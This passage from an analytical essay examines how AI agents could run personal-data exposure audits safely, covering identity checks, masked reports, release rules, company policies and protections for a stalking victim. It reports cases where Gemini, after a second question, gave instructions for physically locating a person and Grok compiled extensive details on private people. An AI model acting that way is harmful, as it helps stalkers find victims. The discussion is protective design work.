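An advocate may have Dana's permission to run an audit but cannot pass a check that the requester is Dana. California's rules address a similar situation by letting authorised agents make access, correction or deletion requests for someone else. "Agent" here means a person or company with permission to act, although people may increasingly give this role to AI agents. A business may ask the agent for proof of the subject's signed permission. It may also ask the subject to verify her own identity or confirm the permission directly, but not to resubmit the request herself. These extra steps don't apply if she has granted a power of attorney under California's probate law.

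Direct confirmation matters most because a former partner can forge a signature. It works only if the business reaches Dana through contact details it found independently. If the supposed advocate supplies Dana's phone number, a friend of his could answer as Dana. The procedure also takes longer, and it excludes subjects whom nobody can contact safely or who are too ill to respond. A power of attorney may help those who are too ill, but someone has to arrange it beforehand.

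Even a genuine confirmation proves only that Dana agreed, and she may have agreed under pressure or without understanding how much the report would contain. California forbids authorised agents from using the information for anything except her request, verification or fraud prevention. This gives her some protection against a careless removal company, but it won't stop someone who has already decided to break the law.

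Parents need a different check because a young child cannot give meaningful consent. For children under 13, California lists several ways to confirm that a requester is the parent or guardian. They include a form signed under penalty of perjury, a card payment that triggers a notice to the account holder, a phone or video call with trained staff, and a government ID checked against a database.

These methods differ in strength. A card payment suggests that the requester is an adult but is weak evidence that he is the child's parent. More importantly, a father whom a court has barred from contact is still the child's father and could pass every check. To detect him, an agent's developer would need information about custody or court orders, which a routine check may not include.

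### Third parties without permission

Some legitimate requesters, such as process servers and many investigative journalists, will never have the subject's permission. For them, the agent would have to check that the purpose is lawful.

According to EPIC's *The Amy Boyer Case*, Boyer's estate argued in court that Docusearch had a duty not to disclose her sensitive information without her knowledge or consent unless there was a legitimate purpose. The court adopted the broader standard of reasonable care and did not list acceptable purposes, so the case offers little guidance on how to check a requester's purpose.

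A practical check would start with a claim that someone else can confirm. A process server could give a court case number and evidence of employment, and a staff member could compare them with the court's public records. This would probably take the staff member minutes or hours. The check would exclude people with good reasons but no paperwork, such as a freelance journalist at the start of an investigation or a woman checking whether a date has a history of violence.

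Someone can also present genuine evidence and still intend harm. A stranger can copy a case number from a public docket. An abusive former partner in a custody dispute may have a real case against Dana and need to serve papers on her, but still intend to wait outside her home. A professional licence is useful but not a guarantee. One of Docusearch's owners was a licensed private investigator.

It may be safer to help these requesters achieve their purpose while limiting who gets the information. A process server needs to get the papers to Dana, and he can sometimes do so without giving her address to the person suing her. The agent cannot count on him to keep the address secret, but it could at least use the case number to identify the dispute behind the request.

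### The invented requests after a check

Suppose a check applied to the 920 invented requests from the Bayes' rule example passes 85 per cent of subjects, 2 per cent of strangers and 50 per cent of partners. These rates are also invented, but they might describe a code sent to an email address that the subject has used for years and that half of the partners can still access.

| Requester | Requests | Pass | Fail |
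|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 900 | 765 | 135 |
| Hostile strangers | 12 | 0.24 | 11.76 |
| Hostile partners or former partners | 8 | 4 | 4 |

On average, the check admits 4.24 hostile requesters, compared with 20 without it. The odds that a requester who passes is genuine rise from 45:1 to about 180:1. But partners make up 94 per cent of the hostile requesters who get through, up from 40 per cent.

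The change occurs because the check distinguishes subjects from strangers much better than it distinguishes them from partners. A subject is 42.5 times as likely as a stranger to pass (likelihood ratio 0.85 ÷ 0.02), but only 1.7 times as likely as a partner (0.85 ÷ 0.50). Halving the strangers' pass rate from 2 to 1 per cent would reduce the number of hostile requesters admitted only from 4.24 to 4.12, while halving the partners' rate from 50 to 25 per cent would reduce it to 2.24.

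The check also turns away 135 subjects to stop about 16 attackers, or between eight and nine subjects per attacker. That is only slightly better than the hypothetical rule of refusing everyone who sounded agitated, which turned away nine per attacker. The important difference is that a subject who fails a check can try another one, while someone who sounds frightened can do little except hide her fear.

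Offering a second way to verify admits more attackers as well as more subjects. Suppose everyone who fails can use another method, which passes 60 per cent of the remaining subjects and the same shares of strangers and partners as before. It would admit 81 more subjects, leaving 54 turned away, but also about 2.2 more hostile requesters, nearly all of them partners. The odds would fall to about 131 to 1. Pavur got a second chance of this kind when the gaming company accepted a forgotten password as an excuse. A developer should therefore make sure the alternative is hard for partners to pass as well as convenient for subjects.

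### Namesakes and coerced subjects

Even if a check never mistakes one person for another, a verified Dana Reyes may receive another Dana's information. A dentist named Dana Reyes could prove her identity with her own passport, ask for everything about Dana Reyes, and get the home address of a different Dana Reyes, who runs on Thursdays. The passport shows that the dentist is a Dana Reyes, but most web pages don't show which Dana they describe.

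On its first order, Docusearch sent Youens the birth dates of several women named Amy Boyer who had no part in the matter, but not of the one he wanted. Have I Been Pwned similarly warns that a username search may return breaches involving someone else who chose the same name. Email addresses cause less confusion because an address normally belongs to one mailbox.

To reduce the risk, an agent can compare each page with details that the check confirmed, such as a date of birth, a face or an email address. A page that matches only the name should not count. This makes the check more intrusive, because the agent has to see some of the verified details rather than just a pass or fail. The report will also miss some real exposures, because many pages about Dana will not contain any of those details.

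The other problem is coercion. If a controlling partner stands beside Dana and tells her to request the audit, she passes every check because she is the subject. She can enter the code, show her passport and look into the camera. He may already know where they live, but the report might reveal an email account she has kept secret or her name on a page connected with the town where she plans to move.

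NIST requires staff who run proofing sessions in person or by live video to be trained to recognise signs of manipulation and coercion, and some of its rules for in-person sessions require a covert way to flag a suspicious case. In an automated check with a document and a selfie, nobody is there to notice someone standing just outside the picture. Even a trained employee might miss that person, and confirming that Dana made the request wouldn't stop the partner, who could wait until the session ends and then read the report on Dana's phone.

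### Identity documents and AI companies

Some AI companies already have identity checks that could support exposure audits. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users may have to verify their identity to use certain capabilities, as part of routine platform checks, or for other safety and legal reasons. They need a physical government-issued photo ID and may also have to take a live selfie. Businesses go through a separate process, which includes providing their registration number.

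Since 2025, OpenAI has had a process for verifying organisations that use its models through its programming interface. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* reports that one identity document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said it introduced the process because a small minority of developers misused its models. Its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity gives approved researchers capabilities that ordinary accounts lack. It requires a government document, bank-style identity checks and information about the security of the user's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* (2026). Some ChatGPT users also have to prove their age, which in Italy involves a selfie, a document or both, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*

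These companies say they verify users for eligibility, age, security and preventing misuse, not to find out whether a user is the person named in a search. A verified account would still help with that, because the company could compare the user's name with the name in the search without collecting another document. But Anthropic promises to use verification data only to confirm who a user is, and it isn't clear whether that would allow the comparison. The comparison would also have the same problems with namesakes and changed surnames.

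Dana asks for an audit because other people already hold too much information about her, but collecting documents to verify her identity creates a new file containing her passport, her face and a reason to think she is worried about being found. Boniface, Fouad and colleagues (2019) count abusive identity checks among the threats in access requests, alongside impersonation and disclosure to the wrong person. *The Security Implications of Data Subject Rights* (2019) explains that under European law, an organisation may not ask for more information than it needs to confirm who someone is.

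Anthropic and OpenAI both use an outside company, Persona, for some of their identity checks. Anthropic states that Persona holds the documents and selfies, and that Anthropic can view them when necessary, such as to review an appeal, but doesn't train models on them. This keeps the images off Anthropic's own systems, but they are still stored. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that the announcement left some users worried about what would happen to their data.

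Less intrusive methods are possible. Pavur and Knerr suggest that a government service could check the documents and give businesses a yes or no. NIST accepts digital credentials such as mobile driving licences, which can be designed to reveal only the details a check needs. Anthropic doesn't accept them and asks for the physical card. Requiring the card may make some kinds of fraud harder, but a user who only needs to prove her name has to show everything printed on it.

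A live face check is hard to justify for a report of race results and conference talks, which an impostor could find with an ordinary search. It is easier to justify before an agent reveals a recent address, because it would probably stop a former partner who might get past a code or a set of personal questions. Dana might still refuse to hand over her passport, in which case the check would turn away an honest user who could have passed it.

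## Refusing, answering in part or running the full search

If Dana won't hand over her passport, the agent can still help her without sending her everything. The partial responses it could give differ in how much her former partner would learn if he had typed the same request.

| Response | What Dana gains | What her former partner gains |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Nothing, unless the refusal points her to other help | Nothing, if the agent refuses before searching |
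| Give removal advice without searching | General instructions she can follow herself | A rough idea of where personal details appear |
| Check only details the user supplies | Whether details she already knows about are public | Confirmation of a correct guess |
| Return a masked report | The kinds and places of exposure | A list of places to look |
| Send the results to a verified address | Everything, if she can open the mailbox | Nothing, unless he can read her mail |
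| Deliver everything in the conversation | Everything | Everything |

### What each response gives away

A refusal can itself reveal information. If an agent searches for someone at a former partner's request, then replies that it has found a current address but can't share it, the former partner learns that there is an address to find. An agent that is going to refuse should do so before it searches, in wording that doesn't depend on what it might have found.

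Advice can turn into directions for finding someone. EPIC's *Dear Chatbots Don't Fuel Data Broker Driven Doxxing* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash declined to give someone's home address but, after a second question, gave instructions for physically locating a person. Removal advice is safer if it covers how to write to a site, what the law entitles Dana to and which account settings to change. Names of people-search sites are harder to judge, because Dana needs them but someone trying to find her could also use them. California already publishes a register of data brokers, though, so an agent that repeats a few names adds little to what is public.

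An agent that checks only the details a user types can still reveal something new, because a yes confirms a guess. Suppose the former partner has heard that Dana moved to one of eight towns, and a public page connects her with the right one. If he asks about one town at a time, he will know the answer after at most seven questions. If the agent lets him ask about several towns at once, he needs only three, because each answer can halve the list.

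The agent can answer more safely about an email address, because it can first send a code there, as Have I Been Pwned does for its sensitive breaches. It can't do this for a town. The agent could limit the number of guesses, but a man deciding between two towns needs only one guess. The check is also a poor audit for Dana, who can't ask about a photograph she has forgotten or a page she never knew existed.

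A masked report lists the kinds and places of exposure but withholds the details. Dana's might list a people-search site that shows her current address and a race result that reveals part of her weekly routine. She could act on that, but if the report named the site, her former partner could find the address by opening it. Leaving out the name protects her better, but then she wouldn't know whom to ask to remove her address. If the site accepts removal requests from third parties, the agent could send one itself and tell the user only that it had done so.

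If the agent sends the results to an address that an independent page connects with Dana, a stranger who asks for them gets nothing, and the message warns her that somebody asked. A man who knew about the feature could also frighten her by triggering one report after another, so a developer would need to limit how often the agent sends them. Against someone who reads her mail, this response protects her no better than delivering everything in the conversation.

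### The release rule

A simple rule for choosing among these responses compares what a release would do in the right hands with what it would do in the wrong ones. Let *p* be the probability that the requester is genuine, *B* the benefit of a good release and *H* the harm of a bad one. The agent should release the report if

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

which is the same as

*H* ÷ *B* < *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

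The right-hand side of the second line is the odds that the requester is genuine. In the invented population of 900 subjects and 20 hostile requesters, those odds are 45 to 1. Full release without a check is therefore better than refusal if a bad release does less than 45 times as much harm as a good release does good. Among requesters who pass the invented identity check, the odds are about 180 to 1, so the limit rises to about 180.

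A masked report changes the ratio of benefit to harm. If it keeps 70 per cent of the benefit and 10 per cent of the harm, the limit becomes 45 × (0.7 ÷ 0.1) = 315 without any check.

A masked report beats refusal when *H* is less than 315 times *B*, but a full report is sometimes better still. Moving from masked to full adds 30 per cent of the benefit and 90 per cent of the harm, so it is worthwhile only if *H* is less than 15 times *B*. Without a check, then, the agent should send the full report when *H*/*B* is below 15, send a masked report when it is between 15 and 315, and refuse when it is above 315.

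The next table shows the results of applying five policies to the whole invented population. Each policy's score is the number of good full releases minus the harm from the bad ones.

| Policy | Bad release 10 times as harmful as a good one is useful | 100 times | 400 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full report to everyone | 700 | −1,100 | −7,100 |
| Masked report to everyone | 610 | 430 | −170 |
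| Full report to those who pass the check | 723 | 341 | −931 |
| Masked report to those who pass the check | 531 | 493 | 366 |

At the lowest ratio, masking does more harm to honest requesters than it prevents. At higher ratios, using both the check and the mask works best. The people who fail the check are 135 subjects and about 16 hostile requesters, so the odds that one of them is genuine are only 8.6 to 1, and the agent should send them a masked report only if the ratio is below 60. At 100, it should instead offer them removal advice and another way to verify.

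Nobody knows the true value of *H*, so it is hard to say which column is realistic. *H* is an average over all bad releases, including those that cause no harm. Suppose an attack does as much harm as 20,000 useful audits do good, and one bad release in a hundred leads to an attack. The average bad release is then 200 times as harmful as a good one is useful. That rules out full release even after the check, but still permits a masked report. If one in ten led to an attack, the ratio would be 2,000, and every policy in the table except refusal would do more harm than good.

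The result also depends heavily on the masking. A masked report that names a free people-search site showing Dana's address might keep 80 per cent of the full report's benefit but also 60 per cent of its harm. The limit would then be 60 rather than 315, which is hardly better than the limit for sending everything.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule lets benefits offset harms even when they fall on different people. When the former partner asks, any benefit goes to him and the harm falls on Dana, who isn't in the conversation and hasn't accepted the risk. A policy that helps 900 people and exposes 20 others may have a net benefit, but the developer still owes those 20 some explanation. The developer could give extra weight to harm to the absent person, which amounts to raising *H*.

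In most cases, an agent that wrongly turns Dana away delays her by a day, because it can help her tomorrow after a better check. But if it sends her address to the wrong man, it can't take it back, and she may have to move again. This favours the more cautious response in a close case, though less strongly for someone whose stalker is already looking for her, because delay can also do irreversible harm.

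The rule sets the value of refusal at zero, which is wrong whether the requester is the subject or an attacker. Refusing the subject leaves them exposed. An attacker who is refused may find the address elsewhere, in which case releasing it would have added less harm than *H*. *H* is close to zero for a conference talk and close to the full amount for a new address, so an agent would do better to apply the rule to each item in the report than to the report as a whole.

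If an agent becomes known for sending full reports, it will attract more hostile requesters, and the 45 to 1 ratio that justified the policy will fall. The 920 requests also leave out advocates, journalists and process servers, whose searches may benefit someone at the subject's expense. Classifying those releases as good or bad requires deciding whose interests count.

### What the companies' rules require

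OpenAI has the most explicit public rule. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, assigns a level of authority to every instruction. Neither users nor developers can override the highest level, "root", and the October 2025 version puts privacy at that level (OpenAI, 2025). The model must decline to give out anyone's private or sensitive details, "even if the information is available somewhere online". What counts as private depends partly on context. For example, a model should give out a mayor's office number but not her personal one.

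The examples changed more than the rule did. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) recommended flatly refusing a user who asked for the mayor's personal number. By October, the recommended reply still refused but also offered the mayor's office details, and help in reaching her through official channels if the user explained why. That reply serves the user's purpose without giving out the number, which is a smaller version of the approach that suits a process server.

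The privacy section makes no exception for people asking about themselves. Read literally, it stops the model from telling Dana that a site displays her home address. She may still paste in pages she has found and have the model organise them, because another rule lets it process material the user supplies, even a directory of other people's phone numbers. OpenAI reasons that someone who already has the content gains little from having it rearranged. An obvious objection is that scattered details can be more dangerous once they are put together. The rule forbids the model to infer missing parts of disallowed content, which ought to stop it from working out Dana's Thursday walk from pages her former partner pasted in, but a summary of those pages might be enough for him to find her.

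OpenAI's Spec already addresses requesters who claim to be the person affected, in its rule against tailoring political persuasion to an individual. In one example, a 41-year-old father asks the model to change his own mind about a candidate, and the model should still give only general arguments. OpenAI reasons that otherwise a user who wanted to manipulate someone else could pose as that person to get around the rule. The same reasoning would justify ignoring "this is me" in a request for an exposure audit. But Dana has more to lose than the father, who misses out only on a tailored argument. If the model ignored her claim, she would lose her chance to find the address before someone else does.

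In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. Both seem to cover a search subject who isn't in the conversation.

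Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar, with the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged, so the 2025 privacy rule is probably still a fair guide. But he found that the explanation of root rules now puts more emphasis on concern about "exposing private personal information" and less on preventing physical harm, which he considers a bad change. In Dana's case the two concerns coincide, because exposing her address would put her in physical danger. Another new provision bars the model from getting round a prohibition by delegating the work. That could help with agents that divide a search into innocent-looking steps, if the model doing each step can tell what the whole search is for.

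OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the revision as a way to help models use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases. A request that is harmless or dangerous depending on who typed it is a difficult case. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) also points out that OpenAI admits its production models do not yet fully match the intended behaviour the Spec describes.

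The other companies write their rules mainly for users, and most of them make what is allowed depend on consent or a legal right. These rules appear in Anthropic's usage policy (2025), Google's prohibited use policy for generative AI (2024), Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama 4 models (2025) and xAI's acceptable use policy (2025).

| Company | Rule on private individuals | Does it allow Dana's self-audit? |
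|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model must not supply private or sensitive information, even if it is online | No stated exception |
| Anthropic | Users may not collect private information, such as non-public contact details, without permission | Yes, if she is Dana |
| Google | Users may not track or monitor people without consent, or use personal data without any consent the law requires | Yes, if she is Dana |
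| Meta | Users may not collect, disclose or infer private or sensitive information without a legal right to do so | Yes, if she is Dana |
| xAI | Users may not violate a person's privacy | Probably, if she is Dana |

A rule based on consent matches contextual integrity much better than OpenAI's rule does, because it distinguishes Dana's request from her former partner's. But an agent can't apply it without knowing which of them is asking. OpenAI's rule blocks both requests because it doesn't depend on who is asking.

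Anthropic also publishes a constitution, a statement of the values and judgement it wants its Claude models to have. The January 2026 version includes privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values that Claude should weigh. In it, Anthropic also asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message, and to choose the response that would be best as a policy towards all of them. According to the constitution, some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one requester in a thousand, or in a million, would misuse the result. This approach is close to the release rule, except that Claude has to supply the numbers.

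Written rules are weak evidence of what a product does. xAI's policy forbids violating people's privacy, but Harrison Dupré's *Elon Musk's Grok Is Providing Extremely Detailed and Creepy Instructions for Stalking* reports that Grok was willing to find and compile extensive information about private people. A rule addressed to users lets the company close an account after a violation, but it doesn't necessarily make the model refuse the request.

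### Safe-completion training

Refusal training teaches a model to sort requests into those it should answer and those it should decline, largely by judging what the user intends. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's alternative, which focuses on the answer rather than the user's intent. The model first learns from examples that include reasoning about the written safety policies. Then, in reinforcement learning, it receives a score for each answer it writes. Unsafe content lowers the score in proportion to its severity, and helpfulness raises it, whether the answer does what the user asked or offers a safe alternative. A model can therefore score higher by giving the harmless part of an answer than by refusing.

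OpenAI compared GPT-5, which it trained this way, with its earlier model o3. GPT-5 was safer on dual-use prompts, its remaining failures were less severe, and it was substantially more helpful.

The method works well for chemistry, where a grader can judge how dangerous an answer about a nerve agent is without knowing who will receive it. The grader can't judge Dana's report that way. If it treats a home address as a severe failure, the trained model will withhold the address from Dana, and if it treats the address as acceptable, the model will give it to him. Judging the output instead of the user's intent makes sense when anyone can claim good intent, but the model can't learn who will read the report by judging its contents more accurately.

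Safe completion is more useful for partial answers, such as advice on removing personal information. That advice is safe to give almost anyone, and a model trained to look for safe alternatives should offer it where an older model would have refused. Because the safety of an answer depends on who receives it, the developer could also put the result of an identity check into the conversation and train the grader to treat revealing the same address as safe if the user passed and unsafe otherwise.

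*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more conservative approach. It leaves the model's refusal boundary in place and steers the response towards explanations and constructive alternatives. If the model refuses profiling requests, it would still refuse Dana's, but it would explain why and suggest what she could do instead, rather than give her a masked report.

Partial answers also have a weakness that bare refusals lack, because a user can combine them. In one conversation, an agent might tell a user which town Dana lives in, and in another, where she works. A grader that scores each answer separately could rate both as mild.

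### Whether refusing helps

Refusal is hardest on people under threat, because they most need to know what a stranger can find and may have the least opportunity to try again. A woman who can use a safe device for ten minutes at a friend's house loses more from a refusal than someone who is curious about an old profile. The audits also do some good, since volunteers in the study by Chen and colleagues used the findings to get material about themselves removed.

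The second objection is that refusal sends people elsewhere. Alternatives are easy to find. People-search sites sell finished profiles, people can run openly released models without monitoring, and a competitor's chatbot may do what the first one wouldn't. Refused users could therefore switch, but nobody seems to have studied how many do.

Refusal could also make some attackers easier to trace and others harder, depending on where they go instead. A man who pays a people-search site may leave his name and card number behind, as Youens did with Docusearch. A man who runs an open model on his own computer leaves no record with anyone else, but he needs more skill. If Dana switches, she may end up paying a site to learn that it displays her address, and she will still not learn what her race results and photographs reveal together.

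The argument for refusal is that small obstacles can stop people even when they are easy to get round. Good evidence for this comes from another field. In 1998 Britain limited the number of paracetamol tablets that shops could sell in one pack. Hawton and colleagues estimated in 2013 that deaths from paracetamol poisoning in England and Wales over the following 11 years were 43 per cent lower than expected from the earlier trend, even though people could still buy several packs from different shops.

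Overdoses are often impulsive, however, while stalking can last for years. Florence continued for 16 years, and a refusal would hardly have stopped him. The comparison better fits a man who types Dana's name late one night after an argument with someone else and goes to bed if the agent declines. No one knows how many hostile requesters are like him, but an agent that needs only a one-sentence request probably attracts more of them than tools that take an evening to set up.

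Refusal may also avoid encouraging the user. Prosecutors wrote that Dadig took ChatGPT's responses as encouragement. An agent that cheerfully compiles a file on a woman who has left the user supplies facts and also treats the project as normal. This is a reason to withhold the file even from someone who could find everything in it on their own.

The arguments against refusal are mostly that it denies people help, while those for it are mostly that it avoids revealing someone's location. An agent can avoid much of this conflict by offering removal advice or a carefully masked report immediately, and giving recent addresses, workplaces and routines only after the user passes a check. Some people who need the full report won't be able to pass, so this doesn't settle the dispute.

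OpenAI's 2025 Spec tells the model never to ask users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. This loses almost nothing, because a claim of good intent is weak evidence, and it spares honest people from being questioned about their motives. In the Spec's example about the mayor, the model does ask the user's purpose, but only to find a better way to help. For the same reason, an agent could ask Dana whether she is worried about a particular person. Her answer might change which exposures to deal with first, but it would not affect what she is allowed to see.

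### Safeguards across conversations

Some patterns of misuse are visible only to the company that runs the agent. OpenAI's 2025 Spec accepts that the model will often lack the context to judge requests involving private material that users supply themselves. It therefore leaves some misuse to precautions outside the model, such as blocking requests, monitoring for unusual activity and responding to reports.

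Rate limits are the simplest of these. If an account could audit only five people a month, a fraudster who wanted a thousand profiles within a month would need 200 accounts. A list of 45 officials would take one account nine months. The limit wouldn't stop Dana's former partner, because he is looking for one person. Investigators and corporate security teams would quickly reach it and would need a separate arrangement, presumably with stronger checks.

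Detecting repeated lookups works better against Florence. Someone who asks about the same woman every week, especially about what has changed, is behaving as he did when he set up alerts on two of his victims. But a careful self-auditor also repeats searches, because details that a site has removed can reappear. Repetition is therefore a reason to ask for proof of control before continuing, but not to assume that the user is a stalker. Lookups of one private person from several unconnected accounts are more suspicious, although they may come from friends checking whether that person is safe.

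To detect either pattern, the company has to record who asked about whom. That record is itself sensitive because it amounts to a list of people somebody is trying to find. Scrambling the names would help less than it seems to, because anyone who had the list and knew the method could scramble "Dana Reyes" and look for a match. Deleting entries after a few weeks would reduce the danger, but the company would miss slower campaigns.

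An agent's own memory can serve the same purpose on a smaller scale. If a user spent last month complaining that Dana had left him, the agent should treat a request today to "check what's online about me, Dana Reyes" very differently. According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 Spec tells models to take a user's history into account without overgeneralising from it or giving away private information. The warning about private information is especially important on a shared account. If Dana ran an audit on Monday and her partner opened the same account on Tuesday, an agent that recalled the results would give him the report without any new search.

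Referral to the police is the most drastic safeguard. OpenAI said in August 2025 that human reviewers examine conversations in which users appear to be planning to harm others, and may refer a case to the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. The Florida man's stated plan to kill his former girlfriend met that description. Москва 24's *ChatGPT передал в ФБР переписку с мужчиной, угрожавшим убить возлюбленнную* (2026), apparently about the same case, reports that the woman confirmed the stalking and gave the police screenshots of his threats. The police therefore had evidence from outside the chat, which they may not have when a lookup is the only reason for suspicion.

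A lower threshold for reporting would catch more stalkers, but a company that reported every agitated requester in the invented population would report nine potential victims for every attacker. Some of those victims would have good reason to fear being reported, for example because their former partner is a police officer. When a lookup is ambiguous, withholding the details and giving the user information about support services is better, because that information is useful to a victim and harmless if given to anyone else.

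The subject of a search has the most at stake and usually doesn't know it took place. A company could let people ask in advance that its agents not compile reports about them. OpenAI already has a form for requesting that ChatGPT leave someone's personal data out of its answers. Verifying identity is a problem here too, but a mistake does less harm, because an impostor who blocks reports about Dana has mostly protected her. She would need a way to lift the block for her own audit, which would require a strong identity check.

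Blocking by name alone would affect everyone who shares the name. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it tried to write certain names, including "David Mayer", a common name. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged that name by mistake. An objection from one Dana Reyes shouldn't block searches for the dentist with the same name, so the company has to hold enough information to tell them apart. Public figures would also use the form to avoid scrutiny, and a company would have to turn some of them down.

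The block must also be hard to detect. If the agent replied that Dana had asked for privacy, her former partner would learn that she was worried and had recently taken steps to hide. It would be safer for the agent to give the same reply it gives for any private person whose details it withholds.

If a company ignores an objection, the subject may be able to complain to a regulator. Canadian authorities have examined OpenAI's compliance with federal and provincial privacy laws in a report of findings published by the OIPC, British Columbia's privacy commissioner. But complaints take time, and someone who doesn't know that an agent has compiled a report about her has no reason to complain. Notifying the subject after each third-party lookup would solve this, but it would also alert people whom journalists are investigating. For private individuals, a delayed notice might be a reasonable compromise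 if the company has a safe way to reach them.

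## Carrying out an audit for the right person

Suppose Dana has passed a check that her former partner could not, so the agent no longer has a reason to hide her details from her. A careless audit could still hurt her if the agent sends a removal request about a stranger's record or leaves her new address on a laptop that someone else can open.

### Threat, scope and other people

The agent should first ask what Dana is worried about and what the person she fears already knows. Her former partner knows the surname she used when they were together, so the search has to cover both that name and her new one. If she were worried about a fraudster, the agent could skip the race results and focus on details that would help someone open an account in her name.

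More details about Dana help the agent recognise her, but any detail it types into a query reaches a search company and perhaps a people-search site. Her date of birth would distinguish her from the dentist who shares her name, and the agent can compare it with what a page shows without putting it in a query.

They also need to agree where the search stops. A sensible limit is pages that anyone can open, with no logging in to accounts, buying leaked data or contacting people who know her. The agent will miss some things this way, but a message to an old friend could get back to her former partner.

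The audit needs a separate limit for relatives and housemates, because Dana can't consent for them. But they may be the ones exposing her, as the Utah girl's relatives did. If Dana's sister has posted a photograph of Dana's new front door, the report should include the photograph but leave out the sister's address and employer. This limit leaves a risk, because a man who knows where the sister lives could follow her to Dana's home. The sister can ask for her own audit, and Dana is probably the best person to suggest it.

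### Seventy findings, five or six of them wrong

Suppose the search produces 70 findings and 92 per cent are right, roughly the accuracy found when volunteers checked their own profiles. The expected number of errors is 70 × 0.08 = 5.6, so about five or six findings would be wrong, and the agent would not have identified which. Findings that belong to the dentist are the most serious errors, because Dana would be reading a stranger's details and might ask a site to delete them.

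The links need checking too. In the volunteer study, Chen and colleagues found that only 70 per cent of the source links were right. A true fact can therefore come with a dead link or a page about somebody else, and neither is any use in a removal request. The agent should reopen each page and record the date before listing it.

Telling Dana that the report is 92 per cent accurate wouldn't help her decide which entries to doubt. Each finding needs its own label, based on evidence she can inspect rather than on how confident the model sounds. The numbers in this table are invented but add up to the same 5.6 errors.

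| Label | Evidence | Findings | Expected errors | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The page shows a detail Dana has proved, such as her email address | 40 | 1.0 | Drafts a removal request |
| Probable | The name and two other details match, such as her club and town | 20 | 1.6 | Asks Dana before drafting |
| Unresolved | Only the name matches, or pages conflict | 10 | 3.0 | Masks the details and sends nothing |

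If Dana checks only the ten unresolved findings, she reads a seventh of the list and can expect to catch more than half of the errors. In practice, errors may be less concentrated under one label, so a developer would need to measure how often findings with each label are wrong.

Masking the unresolved entries protects the other person with the same name. If the agent describes an entry as "a people-search listing for a Dana Reyes in her sixties, in another state", Dana can rule it out without learning where the other woman lives.

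The report should also show whether the agent copied a fact or inferred it. For Dana's Thursday walk, it should list the club's page, the race results and the photograph caption together, so she can see how someone would combine them.

### Ranking by danger

Confidence and danger need separate columns. An unresolved listing that might show Dana's current street deserves her attention before a confirmed race result does.

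The agent can rank findings by what they would add to the former partner's knowledge and how soon he could act on them. Her new street comes first, followed by her new employer and the Thursday walk. Her old addresses go near the bottom, because he used to live at one of them. The order would be different for an identity thief, since old addresses and a date of birth can help him answer security questions. A general sensitivity scale, such as the survey ratings Chen and colleagues collected, would not reflect this difference.

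None of the pages that together reveal Dana's Thursday walk would rank highly alone, so the agent has to rank the conclusion they support and then look for the easiest part to remove. The club controls two of the pages, but Dana wrote the caption and can delete it today. The club's pages would still give away part of her routine, so she might also ask the club to take her name off the results, or train on another day for a while.

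### Full values on a shared screen

Dana needs the exact listing to get it removed. If she lives alone and nobody else can open her phone, hiding the personal details in the report only makes extra work for her. But if she shares the account, an abusive partner could open the conversation and read the complete report, which the identity check was meant to prevent.

A reasonable default is to show the kinds of exposure, let her reveal one value at a time, and create a file only if she asks for one. The agent should also ask whether anyone else can open the device or the account. She may not be able to answer honestly with him beside her, so the default has to protect her even if she says nobody can. Any notification should have a neutral title, because he could read "Your exposure audit is ready" on a locked phone.

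### Drafting requests or sending them

An agent that sends removal requests itself saves Dana hours of filling in forms. But a request gives the recipient new information about her, may concern the wrong person's record, and is hard to withdraw. It is safer for the agent to draft each request, show her what it would disclose, and send only the ones she approves.

Some recipients of opt-out requests ask for more information than they need. Law360's *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker* reports a settlement with an Iowa broker that allegedly required people to provide such information. An agent that fills in every field would disclose it, so agents should stop at any field that seems unrelated to finding the record.

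Dana should delete her posts herself. An agent with access to her accounts could remove photographs she wants to keep or messages she may need in court.

It usually makes sense to start with the original page, because other sites copy from it. In the successful cases, the volunteers who sent erasure requests got both the original and its mirrors removed. If the publisher refuses to remove it, Dana can still try to make the page harder to find.

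Google's "Results about you", launched in 2022, does this for Google Search. Dana enters her name and contact details, and Google alerts her when they appear in search results and lets her request removal. The tool is free and keeps checking after the first search. However, it removes only the search result, so the page stays online, and an agent can still find it through another search engine or by going directly to a people-search site. Google also keeps some results it considers valuable to the public, such as government pages and news.

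Dana may be able to get her data removed from the page itself under the right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR. She could use this right if, for instance, she withdraws the consent an organisation relied on, or the organisation no longer needs the data. The organisation normally has a month to respond and can take two more for a complex request. It may refuse when it needs the data for a legal claim or for freedom of expression, so a newspaper would often have good grounds to refuse. The GDPR also gives her little help against an American people-search site that does no business in Europe.

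In 2014, a European court ruled that people can ask a search engine to drop links from searches for their name, even when the linked page is lawful. In 2019, the same court ruled that the search engine doesn't have to drop them worldwide, so someone searching from another continent may still see them.

### California's deletion platform

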